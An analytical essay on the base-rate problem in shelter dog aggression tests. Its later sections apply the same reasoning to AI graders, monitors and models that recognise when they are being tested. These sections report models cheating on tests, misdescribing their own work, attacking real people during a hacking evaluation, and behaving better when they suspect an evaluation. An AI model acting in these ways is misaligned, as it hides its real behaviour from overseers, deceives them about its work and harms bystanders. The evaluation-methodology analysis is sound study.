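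They had no trustworthy sensitivity or specificity for any shelter test. Instead they borrowed figures from a large review of tools for predicting which people will commit violence, which had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 36%. For 100 dogs, this gives:

| | Would be aggressive at home | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the dog | 15 | 54 | 69 |
| Test passes the dog | 1 | 30 | 31 |
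| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Of the 69 flagged dogs, 54 (78%) are false alarms. Patronek and Bradley then tried what they call wildly optimistic values, 85% for both sensitivity and specificity, and still only 52% of flagged dogs would be aggressive. Bites that send the victim to a doctor have a base rate of about 1.3%. At that rate, the test with the borrowed figures would be right for about 2% of the dogs it flagged.

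The coin comparison in the paper's title is a little misleading. If a shelter tossed a coin to decide which dogs to flag, 16% of the flagged dogs would be aggressive, the same share as among all its dogs. With the optimistic test, 52% of flagged dogs would be aggressive, more than three times that share. The comparison holds only in the sense that a flagged dog is about as likely to be harmless as aggressive. A flag is therefore a decent reason to watch a dog more closely, but not to kill it.

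The same calculation can be done with measured values from Marder's food-guarding test, which had a sensitivity of 39% and a specificity of 87%. If a test with those values screened 1,000 dogs, 160 of them aggressive, it would flag 172, of which 63 (36%) would be aggressive. It would pass 828, of which 730 would be harmless. Choosing only from the dogs that passed, rather than at random from all 1,000, would raise an adopter's chance of getting a harmless dog from 84% to about 88%.

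### A pass that mostly repeats the base rate

With a base rate of 16%, a shelter that passed every dog untested, or decided by coin toss, would have a negative predictive value of 84%. As the behaviour becomes rarer, this figure approaches 100%, so a test can hardly improve on it. The table below uses Marder's error rates and varies only the base rate.

| Base rate | Harmless dogs, no test | Harmless dogs among those that pass | Aggressive dogs among those flagged |
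|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 88.3% | 36% |
| 5% | 95% | 96.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.3% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.93% | 0.3% |

In the bottom row, a shelter could truthfully advertise that 99.93% of the dogs it passes are harmless, although its test misses 61% of the aggressive ones. Reporting how far a pass lowers the risk is more informative. In the top row, a pass lowers the probability of aggression from 16% to 11.7%, a cut of about a quarter. In the bottom row the cut is 30%, and it would not get much bigger however rare the behaviour became.

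This matters when people praise a test for how often its passes are correct. *Development and Validation of an Observational Behavior Tool (LIFE™)*, a 2026 paper on a different way of assessing shelter dogs, says that Christensen and colleagues found a reasonable negative predictive value for food guarding and aggression towards owners. But their study had no comparison group, so that value may owe more to the base rate than to the test.

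The error rates in the 2019 review by Patronek, Bradley and Arps are similarly easy to misread. In the studies that reported errors, mostly on owned dogs, the mean "false-positive rate" was 35.1% and the mean "false-negative rate" 25.6%, according to the National Canine Research Council. The reviewers then estimated both rates for typical shelters, where aggression is less common, and got 63.8% and 8.5%. They kept each test's sensitivity and specificity the same, so these figures must be the shares of flags and of passes that are wrong. The tests would still miss the same proportion of aggressive dogs, even though the drop from 25.6% to 8.5% looks like an improvement.

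Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason. The review cites a test whose results matched whether dogs bit at home in 81.8% of cases. Correcting for matches expected by chance lowered the figure to 42%.

The reviewers also found little evidence that the tests give consistent results. Of the 17 studies, five measured whether different raters agreed, and three of those found acceptable agreement. Six studies tried to show that dogs behave similarly when retested, and only two had any success. The National Canine Research Council's *Unvalidated, unreliable, and unnecessary* reports that the reviewers want a moratorium on using the tests "as the sole determinant of a dog's fate".

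### Objections to the simulation

Patronek and Bradley can be criticised for taking their accuracy figures from tools for predicting human violence. They reply that there is little reason to expect dog tests to outperform tools with 30 years of research behind them. A better answer is to use figures from real dog tests, again with a base rate of 16%.

| Source of the accuracy figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Aggressive dogs among those flagged | Harmless dogs among those that pass |
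|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 16% | 84% |
| SAFER, on pets | 60% | 50% | 19% | 87% |
| Tools for human violence | 92% | 36% | 22% | 96% |
| Modified Assess-a-Pet, on pets | 73% | 59% | 25% | 92% |
| Tools for human offending in general | 41% | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| Marder's food-guarding test | 39% | 87% | 36% | 88% |
| Patronek and Bradley's optimistic case | 85% | 85% | 52% | 97% |
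| Dutch SAB test, on pets | 67% | 95% | 72% | 94% |

The borrowed figures are about right for the two common American tests. The last row uses figures that Patronek and Bradley cite in their own paper, from a validation of the SAB test on 330 owned dogs in which a single aggressive incident counted as a positive result. With these values, a flag is correct 72% of the time, whereas Patronek and Bradley argue that it is at best not much better than a coin flip for "any plausible combination" of values.

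The SAB test does well because of its specificity. Harmless dogs outnumber aggressive ones by about five to one in this population, so cutting false alarms from 15% to 5% of harmless dogs helps more than the lower sensitivity hurts. It is unclear whether any test could reach 95% specificity in a shelter. The SAB test was validated on pets, some of them seen by behaviour consultants, and van der Borg's later evaluation of it was much less favourable. Her 1991 study did follow shelter dogs into new homes, and Patronek and Bradley calculate from it that either 61% or 41% of the flags were right, depending on how they read one of its tables.

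Misses and false alarms also do different amounts of harm. Keeping a flagged dog out of homes makes sense if the harm from a miss times the probability that the dog is aggressive exceeds the harm from a false alarm times the probability that it is harmless. With 15 aggressive and 54 harmless dogs among those flagged, a miss would have to be more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A badly bitten child would far exceed that threshold, but most of the 15 dogs would growl or snap without injuring anyone. If only bites that need a doctor count, the shelter would hold back, and might kill, about 53 harmless dogs for each dangerous one.

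A shelter can look for more evidence before deciding what to do with a flagged dog. The ASPCA's *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* advises against killing a dog because of its behaviour in one test unless the aggression was egregious, such as a bite that needs medical treatment. Otherwise, it advises that shelters should treat aggression in a test as valid only if the dog also shows it somewhere else. By the odds formula, a flag from a test as accurate as Marder's raises the probability of aggression from 16% to 36%, and a second flag from an equally accurate and independent source would raise it to 63%. The real gain would be smaller if both observations were of the same frightened dog in the same building, because they would not be independent.

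*In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters* (Paterson, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) accepts that the tests predict problem behaviour poorly, but still supports using them, along with the dog's history and staff observations, to match dogs with adopters and to choose dogs for training. Based on the simulation, Sheila D'Arpino, then research director at Maddie's Fund, suggested that shelters send friendly dogs straight to adoption and save their effort for the doubtful ones (Maddie's Fund, 2016). This raises the base rate of aggression among the dogs that staff test. If half of the doubtful dogs were aggressive, a flag from a test like Marder's would be right 75% of the time.

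Critics can also point out that Patronek is a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, which argues publicly against the tests, and that Bradley is its employee. Both declare these ties. Anyone can redo their arithmetic, so the ties matter mainly for the choice of inputs. Judging by the table, these seem reasonable, except for the claim about "any plausible combination". The ASPCA's doubts about the tests rest partly on Patronek and Bradley's calculation, and the review *Welfare Under Transient Pressure* (2026) relies on their 2019 work, so there are fewer independent sources than the citations suggest.

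The critics' preferred alternatives have no established error rates either. The ASPCA says it is unknown whether any source of information predicts behaviour in a home better than the others. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* (2026) cites a study of 37 factors that rehoming staff thought important, only four of which had evidence linking them to human safety. The formulas also apply to a volunteer's opinion of a dog after a walk.

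### Returns before and after a shelter began testing

If testing protects adopters, fewer dogs should be returned for aggression after a shelter starts testing. In Bollen and Horowitz's *Behavioral evaluation and demographic information in the assessment of aggressiveness*, these returns fell from 5% of adopted dogs in the year before testing to 3.5% during the two years of the study (P = 0.05). Serious incidents became much less common, and total returns also fell.

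The National Canine Research Council's commentary lists other possible causes, such as community education programmes, disease, the economy or ordinary fluctuation, and suggests that the shelter should have gone back to not testing to see whether returns rose. This is a fair criticism, particularly of a result on the edge of statistical significance. It applies less to another finding, that among the dogs that passed, those the test had classed as "borderline" were more likely than the rest to be returned for aggression (P = 0.028). Both groups came from the same period, so a change in the economy can't explain the difference.

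Suppose the test caused the whole fall, and 5% of all dogs would have come back for aggression without it. The shelter failed 39% of its dogs, and 3.5% of those that passed came back for aggression, so about 7% of the failed dogs would have come back if they had been placed. The failed dogs were about twice as risky as those that passed, but about 93% of them would not have come back for aggression. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the shelter received similar dogs in both periods and had previously placed the kinds of dogs it later failed. Returns also understate aggression, because many owners keep a dog that growls at them.

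### Dogs whose later behaviour nobody sees

Bollen and Horowitz could not check such an estimate, because the shelter killed 759 of the 796 dogs that failed. Six went to homes, far too few to learn from. Bollen and Horowitz note that 86% of the failed dogs had failed several items, which they take as a sign of general aggressive tendencies. But a frightened dog may fail several items in one session with one assessor and still be safe in a home.

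The missing dogs make it impossible to work out the test's sensitivity. About 1,220 dogs passed, and if 3.5% of them came back for aggression, the test missed about 43. The follow-up data are then consistent with any sensitivity from zero, if none of the 796 failed dogs would have come back for aggression, to 95%, if all of them would have.

Many other shelters lose the same information. *Characteristics and Adoption Success of Shelter Dogs Assessed as Resource Guarders* cites a survey in which about half of American shelters did not offer food-aggressive dogs for adoption. In *Results of Behavioral Evaluations Predict Length of Stay for Shelter Dogs*, no test item brought out dangerous behaviour in more than 4.1% of the 975 dogs, but the shelter had released all of them for adoption, so the figure reveals little about the dogs it held back.

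Placing flagged dogs, as in Marder's study, recovers only part of it, because warned adopters may avoid the trigger and many adopters never answer. Warnings may also increase reports of aggression, because an adopter who expects it may be quicker to report it.

Shelter staff hear about a miss when an adopter brings back a dog that has bitten someone, but if the shelter kills dogs that fail, staff never learn which failures were false alarms. This probably pushes shelters towards stricter pass marks.

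A researcher could fill in the table by letting people adopt dogs that failed the test, but Patronek and Bradley consider this unethical and impractical. A few nights in a foster home could partly substitute for adoption. The ASPCA thinks such a stay may be the most accurate guide to a dog's behaviour after adoption, though an experienced fosterer may prevent problems that a new owner would not. Alternatively, shelters could stop testing and see whether more people get hurt.

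### What happened when nine shelters dropped the food test

*The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* (Mohan-Gibbons, Dolan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment mentioned earlier. Nine shelters used the food item in September and October 2015 and left it out in November and December.

| | With the food item | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs taken in | 7,112 | 7,068 |
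| Dogs identified as food guarders | 571 (8%) | 207 (3%) |
| Severe guarders | 95 | 35 |
| Severe guarders as a share of all guarders | 17% | 17% |
| Adopted guarders returned | 9% | 11% |
| All adopted dogs returned | 10% | 13% |

Injuries did not increase, but there were only 104 in total. Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues recommend that shelters stop using the food-guarding test. They had good reason to look for a change, because guarders stayed longer in the shelter than other dogs and were more likely to die there (15.4% against 10.9%).

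The study's conclusion that staff find the severe guarders with or without the test is weaker than it looks. It rests on the severe share staying at 17%, but that is 17% of the dogs identified as guarders, and this group shrank by almost two thirds. The number of severe guarders fell from 95 with the test to 35 without it, out of nearly the same number of dogs. The data do not show whether staff overlooked about 60 severe guarders or the fake hand had provoked severe guarding in dogs that would not otherwise have shown it.

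The count of injuries is also too small to rule out a modest increase. Adopters reported only 43 injuries at home over the whole study. Eight came from the 316 adopted dogs identified as guarders (2.5%), and the other 35 came from about 7,600 dogs (0.5%). So the label was still somewhat informative about risk, even though some of those injured had been pulled over by a dog on a walk. But 97.5% of the adopted guarders caused no reported injury, and most of the injuries came from dogs not identified as guarders.

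Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues call the rise in returns too small to matter. It is about 125 extra dogs, and is similar in size to the fall in total returns after Bollen and Horowitz's shelter began testing. Both results compare one period with another. November and December may differ from September and October for reasons unrelated to testing, so anyone who rejects Bollen and Horowitz's result because of confounding should be equally cautious about this one.

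The experiment also showed that testing could make staff less diligent. At one shelter, staff had not been reporting dogs that guarded food in their kennels because they assumed the test would catch them. After the test stopped, many shelters found that their staff became more diligent about noticing and reporting food guarding. A comparison made while the test was running would therefore have underestimated what staff could find without it.

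### A grader searching for one conversation in 100,000

AI developers face the base-rate problem when they search conversations for misbehaviour. People can't read them all, so a second model, the grader, labels them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 100 queries, eight of them malicious. It correctly flags about seven malicious queries and wrongly flags about nine benign ones.

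Many kinds of misbehaviour are far rarer than that. In Williams and colleagues' data, the graders labelled 0.8 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 as extremist content and 5 as disallowed content about self-harm. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity searches a million conversations for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
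| Grader flags it | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Grader passes it | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Nine of the 1,009 flags are real, or 0.9%. For half the flags to be real, the grader could wrongly flag at most nine clean conversations in a million, which means a specificity of about 99.999%.

Graders can reach very high specificity for some behaviours. If OpenAI's graders flagged 0.8 replies per 100,000 as extremist, they wrongly flagged at most that many, so their specificity in that category was better than 99.999%. But we can't tell from the rate alone how many of those flags were wrong, or how many extremist replies the graders missed.

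Subtler behaviours are much harder to grade. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) planted manipulation in half of a set of AI responses and asked other models to find it. When the instructions described the type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of the clean responses and missed 12% of the manipulative ones. At those error rates, if one response in 100,000 were manipulative, about one flag in 11,000 would be real. When the instructions left out the type, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulation, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of the clean responses. These models are from 2025, but GPT-5.4, released in 2026, still missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10% when it wasn't told the type.

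Staff can read the 1,009 flagged transcripts, or run a second grader on them first. If the second grader were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, it would keep about eight of the nine real cases and one of the 1,000 false alarms. Graders built on similar models probably share some of their mistakes, which would leave more false alarms.

Developers who only want to know how common the behaviour is can correct the count instead. If the grader flags a share *r* of real cases and a share *f* of clean ones, the true rate is (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from a calibration dataset. It works well for common behaviours, but when the behaviour is rare, a small error in *f* can badly distort the result. In the example above, the grader flags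 0.1009% of conversations and *f* is 0.1%. Estimating *f* at 0.101% would make the corrected rate negative, and estimating it at 0.099% would make the corrected rate about twice the true one.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Pinterest, where an AI model labels a daily sample of posts. They calculate that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags one clean post in 1,000, about half of the flags are false, so they write the model's instructions mainly to avoid false flags. They also sample risky-looking posts more often, which raises the base rate among the labelled posts, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

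A low flag rate can understate how often an AI system fails, just as a pass can understate a dog's risk of aggression. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that monitored AI agents handling transactions and detected only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect that people had found. With a grader like that, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The grader reported no defects in one set of conversations, but without human checks that result gave almost no information about the true rate.

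The comparison with an untested dog also has a counterpart in AI testing. Williams and colleagues compared their deployment simulation with a forecast that every misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than that forecast. But it was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is when a developer most needs a test.

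### Models that never reach users

A developer that finds a serious fault before release can retrain the model and release the new version. Users never use the failing version, so nobody learns how often it would have misbehaved with them. Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with real use, all for models that OpenAI had released. A forecast alarming enough to stop a release could not have been among them. Their results are therefore evidence about models that OpenAI considered fit to release, much as Christensen's are about dogs that passed.

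When a developer uses the same test to retrain a model and to judge the result, a better score may mean that the fault is gone, or only that the model no longer shows it in the situations the test contains. Similarly, an owner could train a dog to accept a fake hand in its food bowl. The dog would then pass that part of the test, but it might still bite a child who reached for the bowl.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 candidate models have a serious fault and the test catches 60 of them. If the developer scrapped those 60, it would release 40 faulty models. If it instead retrained them against the test until they passed, and the training removed the fault from only half, it would release 70 faulty models. The test's sensitivity on new models would not change, but a pass would be weaker evidence that a model is safe. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of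 training and using them only for the final decision.

Unlike a shelter, a developer can keep a version that fails, replay past conversations with it and count how often the fault appears, without exposing any user to it. This would show whether the test had raised a false alarm, at least for familiar kinds of conversation, though the answer could still be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues' simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the rate after release.

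## Artificial settings, stand-in stimuli and the recognition of tests

A shelter dog usually takes its behaviour test in an unfamiliar room, with a tester it has never met. Older tests for working dogs, such as herding trials, resembled the work itself, so breeders could reasonably expect a dog that did well in the test to do well at work. Rayment, De Groef and colleagues (2015) point out in *Applied personality assessment in domestic dogs* that shelter tests lack this advantage, because their situations are quite unlike those a pet meets in a home.

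They also argue that one test in one place cannot separate a dog's personality from what it has learned or what it wants at that moment. Their example is a person who recoils from a spider, which is weak evidence that the person is fearful in general. Similarly, a dog that growls at the stranger in a hat and coat may dislike hats rather than be generally aggressive.

### How the setting changes the dog's behaviour

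According to research that Rayment and colleagues review, shelters are highly stressful for dogs, and being in one affects how a dog behaves with strangers, including the tester.

Stress can cause aggression or hide it. A frightened dog may growl at a stranger who leans over it, though it would never growl at its family. Another may freeze, and a scorer who counts only growls, snaps and bites cannot tell it from a calm dog. The dog that froze may start to growl at visitors only when it feels secure in its new home. A more lenient pass mark therefore can't correct for stress, because it would help the first dog but still pass the second.

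Waiting a few days before the test gives a dog time to settle, but it is unclear how many days are enough. Barnard, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting a Previously Validated Temperament Test in Shelter Dogs*, tested 50 dogs at two shelters in Northern Ireland and found that time in the shelter had no significant effect on the results. But every dog had been there for at least a week, so the finding doesn't cover the first few days, when many shelters test. Barnard and colleagues also think a dog needs some months in a home to show its true personality, far longer than a shelter can wait.

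Housing may also affect how dogs behave in the test. At one of the two shelters, dogs spent the day in pairs and could see their neighbours through wire mesh. They were friendlier to other dogs in the test than dogs at the other shelter, which lived alone behind visual barriers (P = 0.002). The shelters also took in somewhat different dogs, so housing may not be the cause. If housing is the cause, the same dog could pass at one shelter and fail at the other, which would fit Donaldson's finding that repeat tests agreed within a shelter but not between shelters.

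There is less evidence on how the owner's presence affects how a dog behaves in a test. An owner might calm a nervous dog or give it somebody to defend, and the Dutch SAB test includes items with and without the owner. A stray has no owner, so a shelter test can't show how it would behave with one present.

Some aggression is also aimed at the owner, and a stranger may never see it. Van den Berg (2003) tested 83 golden retrievers, and many of those whose owners described them as aggressive showed little or no aggression in the test. Some owners may have exaggerated, but an owner has years of experience with the dog at home, far more than a tester can get from one session.

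### A doll, a rubber hand and two stuffed dogs

Testers can't safely use a real toddler to test whether a dog bites toddlers, so many use a doll. *The Use of Novel Stimuli as Indicators of Aggressive Behavior in Dogs* (2004) compared how 100 patients at Cornell University's behaviour clinic reacted to a doll with how their owners said they behaved with children aged one to six. The doll was a metre tall, with glassy blue eyes and a polka-dotted dress. The tester held it by the hair, moved it jerkily towards the dog, petted the dog with its hands, dropped it and used it to corner the dog. Four judges who did not know the dogs' histories then classified the reactions from video.

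Five dogs had no usable history with children. The paper gives most of the counts for the other 95, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Reaction to the doll | Had been aggressive to a child | Had not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fearful only | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Normal | 13 | 24 | 37 |
| Total | 52 | 43 | 95 |

If only an aggressive reaction counts as a flag, the doll test has a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 91%. Of the 37 dogs that reacted normally, nine had snapped at or bitten a child. The paper concludes that errors of both kinds are too frequent for the test to be used to decide a dog's future. It also reports a false-positive rate of 35%, but that figure includes as false alarms eight dogs that had barked or growled at children, along with the four that had done nothing.

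These error rates are better than those of most tests in the previous section. In a shelter where 16% of dogs were aggressive, 54% of the dogs flagged would be aggressive. The test would probably do worse in a real shelter, because the dogs in this study came from a behaviour clinic, where more than half had already been aggressive to a child and many cases were presumably obvious. The study was also retrospective. In van der Borg's 1991 study, five of the seven dogs that were aggressive to a doll were later aggressive to children in their new homes. This also suggests that aggression to a doll predicts aggression to children, but seven dogs is a very small sample.

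The artificial hand did worse. Of the 40 dogs diagnosed with "dominance aggression", which is usually aimed at family members, only nine threatened or attacked the hand without signs of fear, and ten reacted normally to it. No dog without the diagnosis threatened or attacked the hand without signs of fear, so this reaction was a reliable sign of the diagnosis but missed most of the dogs that had it. A stranger was holding the hand, which may explain much of the difference. Some dogs may also have taken it for a toy.

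The doll does not smell or move like a child, and some dogs that had bitten children did not react aggressively to it, so they could apparently tell the two apart. Other dogs had always been good with children but reacted aggressively to the doll, perhaps because they were used to children and found the doll alarming. The clinic could have contributed to both kinds of error, since dogs there could see, smell and sometimes hear animals in distress, which may have inhibited some dogs and frightened others.

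Researchers have also tried using model dogs as stimuli, so that real dogs don't have to be growled at. Earlier studies found only weak correlations between dogs' reactions to real and fake dogs. Barnard and colleagues tested a toy husky and a toy Finnish lapdog, each matched with a real dog of roughly similar size. A handler led the test dog into the room, waited 15 seconds five metres from the real or toy dog, then approached to within a metre and waited again. The researchers scored 21 behaviours from video and combined them into four dimensions.

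| Dimension | Correlation, large real and fake dogs | Correlation, small real and fake dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Cautiousness | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Assertiveness (staring, stiffening) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fearfulness | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The correlations are moderate at best, although Barnard and colleagues call them high. A shelter that used the toy husky would often misjudge how an individual dog would react to a real one. Part of the correlation may also come from the test setting. The dogs met all four stimuli in the same room, on a leash and with the same two handlers, so a dog that was nervous about the room would have seemed nervous each time.

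The study also provides little evidence about dangerous dogs, because staff had excluded any they considered unsafe, the real stimulus dogs were calm and friendly, and the handlers allowed no contact. Unlike a toy, a real dog can growl, which might have provoked a fight.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests of AI models also use stand-ins, such as the simulated users and documents in Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. In an early case, Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text for a planted sentence when it wrote that somebody might have inserted the sentence to see whether it was paying attention.

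*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish tests from real use. It separates this ability from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on its conclusion. A model could have the ability and seldom use it, just as a dog that can tell a doll from a child may not care about the difference.

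The easiest of the three main ways to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does this when it tests models before release. In one such test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

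A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Monitoring can also change what a model writes. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

The second method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

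Li and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The answers also depend heavily on the question. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 labelled almost none of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but more than 89% of them when asked about their origin.

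The third method is to look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in internal activity to get a "direction", then measured how far each new prompt moved the model along it. In all six open models, this measure separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal score hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test (correlations below 0.19).

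This does not prove that the models recognised the tests without saying so. The real prompts came from users' chats and the test prompts from a set of questions about honesty, so the internal score may partly reflect differences in subject and style. The correlation would also be hard to detect when so few outputs mention a test. Still, a developer that finds no mention of testing in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model did not recognise the test.

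Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's tests of the model, also examines whether the model's internal awareness of being tested affected what it did. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

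The 43% and UK AISI's 96% do not conflict, because they come from different tests and it is much easier to wonder about being tested than to act on that suspicion. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate readers can't tell whether to trust Anthropic's other results more or less.

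### What recognition does to a failure rate

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *w* of test runs. It misbehaves at a rate *a* when it suspects a test and at a rate *b* when it does not. The developer measures

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Users who never arouse the model's suspicion will see failures at rate *b*. If *w* = 96% and a model never misbehaves when suspicious but does so in 10% of other runs, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.4%, one twenty-fifth of the rate those users will see. Only about 40 of 1,000 test runs will provide direct evidence about *b*.

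A test can also overstate the risk, because a model may misbehave when it thinks that the scene is fake and nobody will be hurt. If *a* is 10% and *b* is zero, the developer measures 9.6% and may hold back a harmless model. Awareness causes no error when *a* equals *b*. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude, under which the model should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

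Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test may give inaccurate estimates of *a* and *b*. The scenes that arouse no suspicion may also be the least tempting, and in some runs the model will recognise the test without saying so. UK AISI tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for sabotage of safety research. Neither attempted any spontaneously, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

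### Experiments that change awareness

The better approach is to change the model's awareness and keep everything else the same, most simply by telling the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with a programming task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding one line at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

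The experiment covers one task, and its author calls the result tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026), a larger study of how models' own values bias their answers, is consistent with that result. Its researchers reran their main experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The models mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell sharply. The researchers infer that silent awareness of being tested had not been causing the bias, since the note would not have affected a model that already knew.

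Both results can be read another way. Telling a model "your behaviour is being measured" informs it, but also hints that it should behave, and the model might respond to the hint as an employee might to a sign about cameras. Fable 5.1 may have shown no response because it was indifferent to tests, or because it had recognised the task as a test without being told.

Researchers can avoid the hint by "steering", which means adding or subtracting an internal direction while the model runs. One team trained a model to add certain annotations to its code during tests and leave them out otherwise. Steering it towards "deployment" made it leave them out more often, even when the prompt still contained a clue that it was being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), an earlier experiment on ordinary models shifted safety-related behaviour by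 steering test awareness, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a confound in steering. The direction for "this is a test" may overlap with the direction for "refuse this request", so if a steered model complies with a harmful request, the researcher can't tell whether steering weakened its recognition of the test or its tendency to refuse.

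In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it had called the people it targeted "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation, where they added evidence to the model's own summary of its work showing that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test.

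With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. It may have recognized the replay as a simulation, which would make the attacks less alarming. Even so, its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its actions, which is a problem for measuring awareness by asking.

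The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment. After reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may be partly due to its greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led models to hold back. A model that suspects its conduct is being judged tends to restrain itself, but one that suspects the people involved are not real may do things it would otherwise avoid. A single percentage for evaluation awareness does not separate these two suspicions.

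### Strangeness and purpose

Dogs and models are comparable up to a point. Some dogs tolerated the doll but bit children, and some models behave well in a staged scene but badly in a real one. In both cases, the stand-in differs from the real thing in ways that affect how the dog or model behaves.

A dog reacts only to how the situation looks, smells and feels. It does not know that staying calm will get it offered for adoption, so it can't stay calm for that reason. A strange room will make some harmless dogs growl and some dangerous ones freeze, but there is no general reason for these errors to favour a pass. An AI model can work out what the test is for and what the assessor hopes to see, so the errors in its test results can favour a pass.

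A model can behave differently in a test without having a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to be more sycophantic also made it more sensitive to being evaluated. A model that has learned to please whoever is asking may just be doing the same with its testers.

Making a test more realistic helps less when the subject can infer its purpose. A doll that smelled and moved like a toddler would fool more dogs, but an AI model may still suspect a trap in a realistic office with an unguarded chance to commit fraud, because the opportunity is too convenient. peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the deliberately tempting tasks, yet exploited an accidental flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark. The model also misdescribed its own solutions, and its account at first seemed more reliable than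 the graders that had flagged the model. A developer that used only the tempting tasks would have thought the model far more honest than it was.

Unlike dogs' ability to spot dolls, models' ability to spot tests is improving over time. A test that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's, so developers have to measure this ability again for each release.

### Remedies for dogs and their counterparts for models

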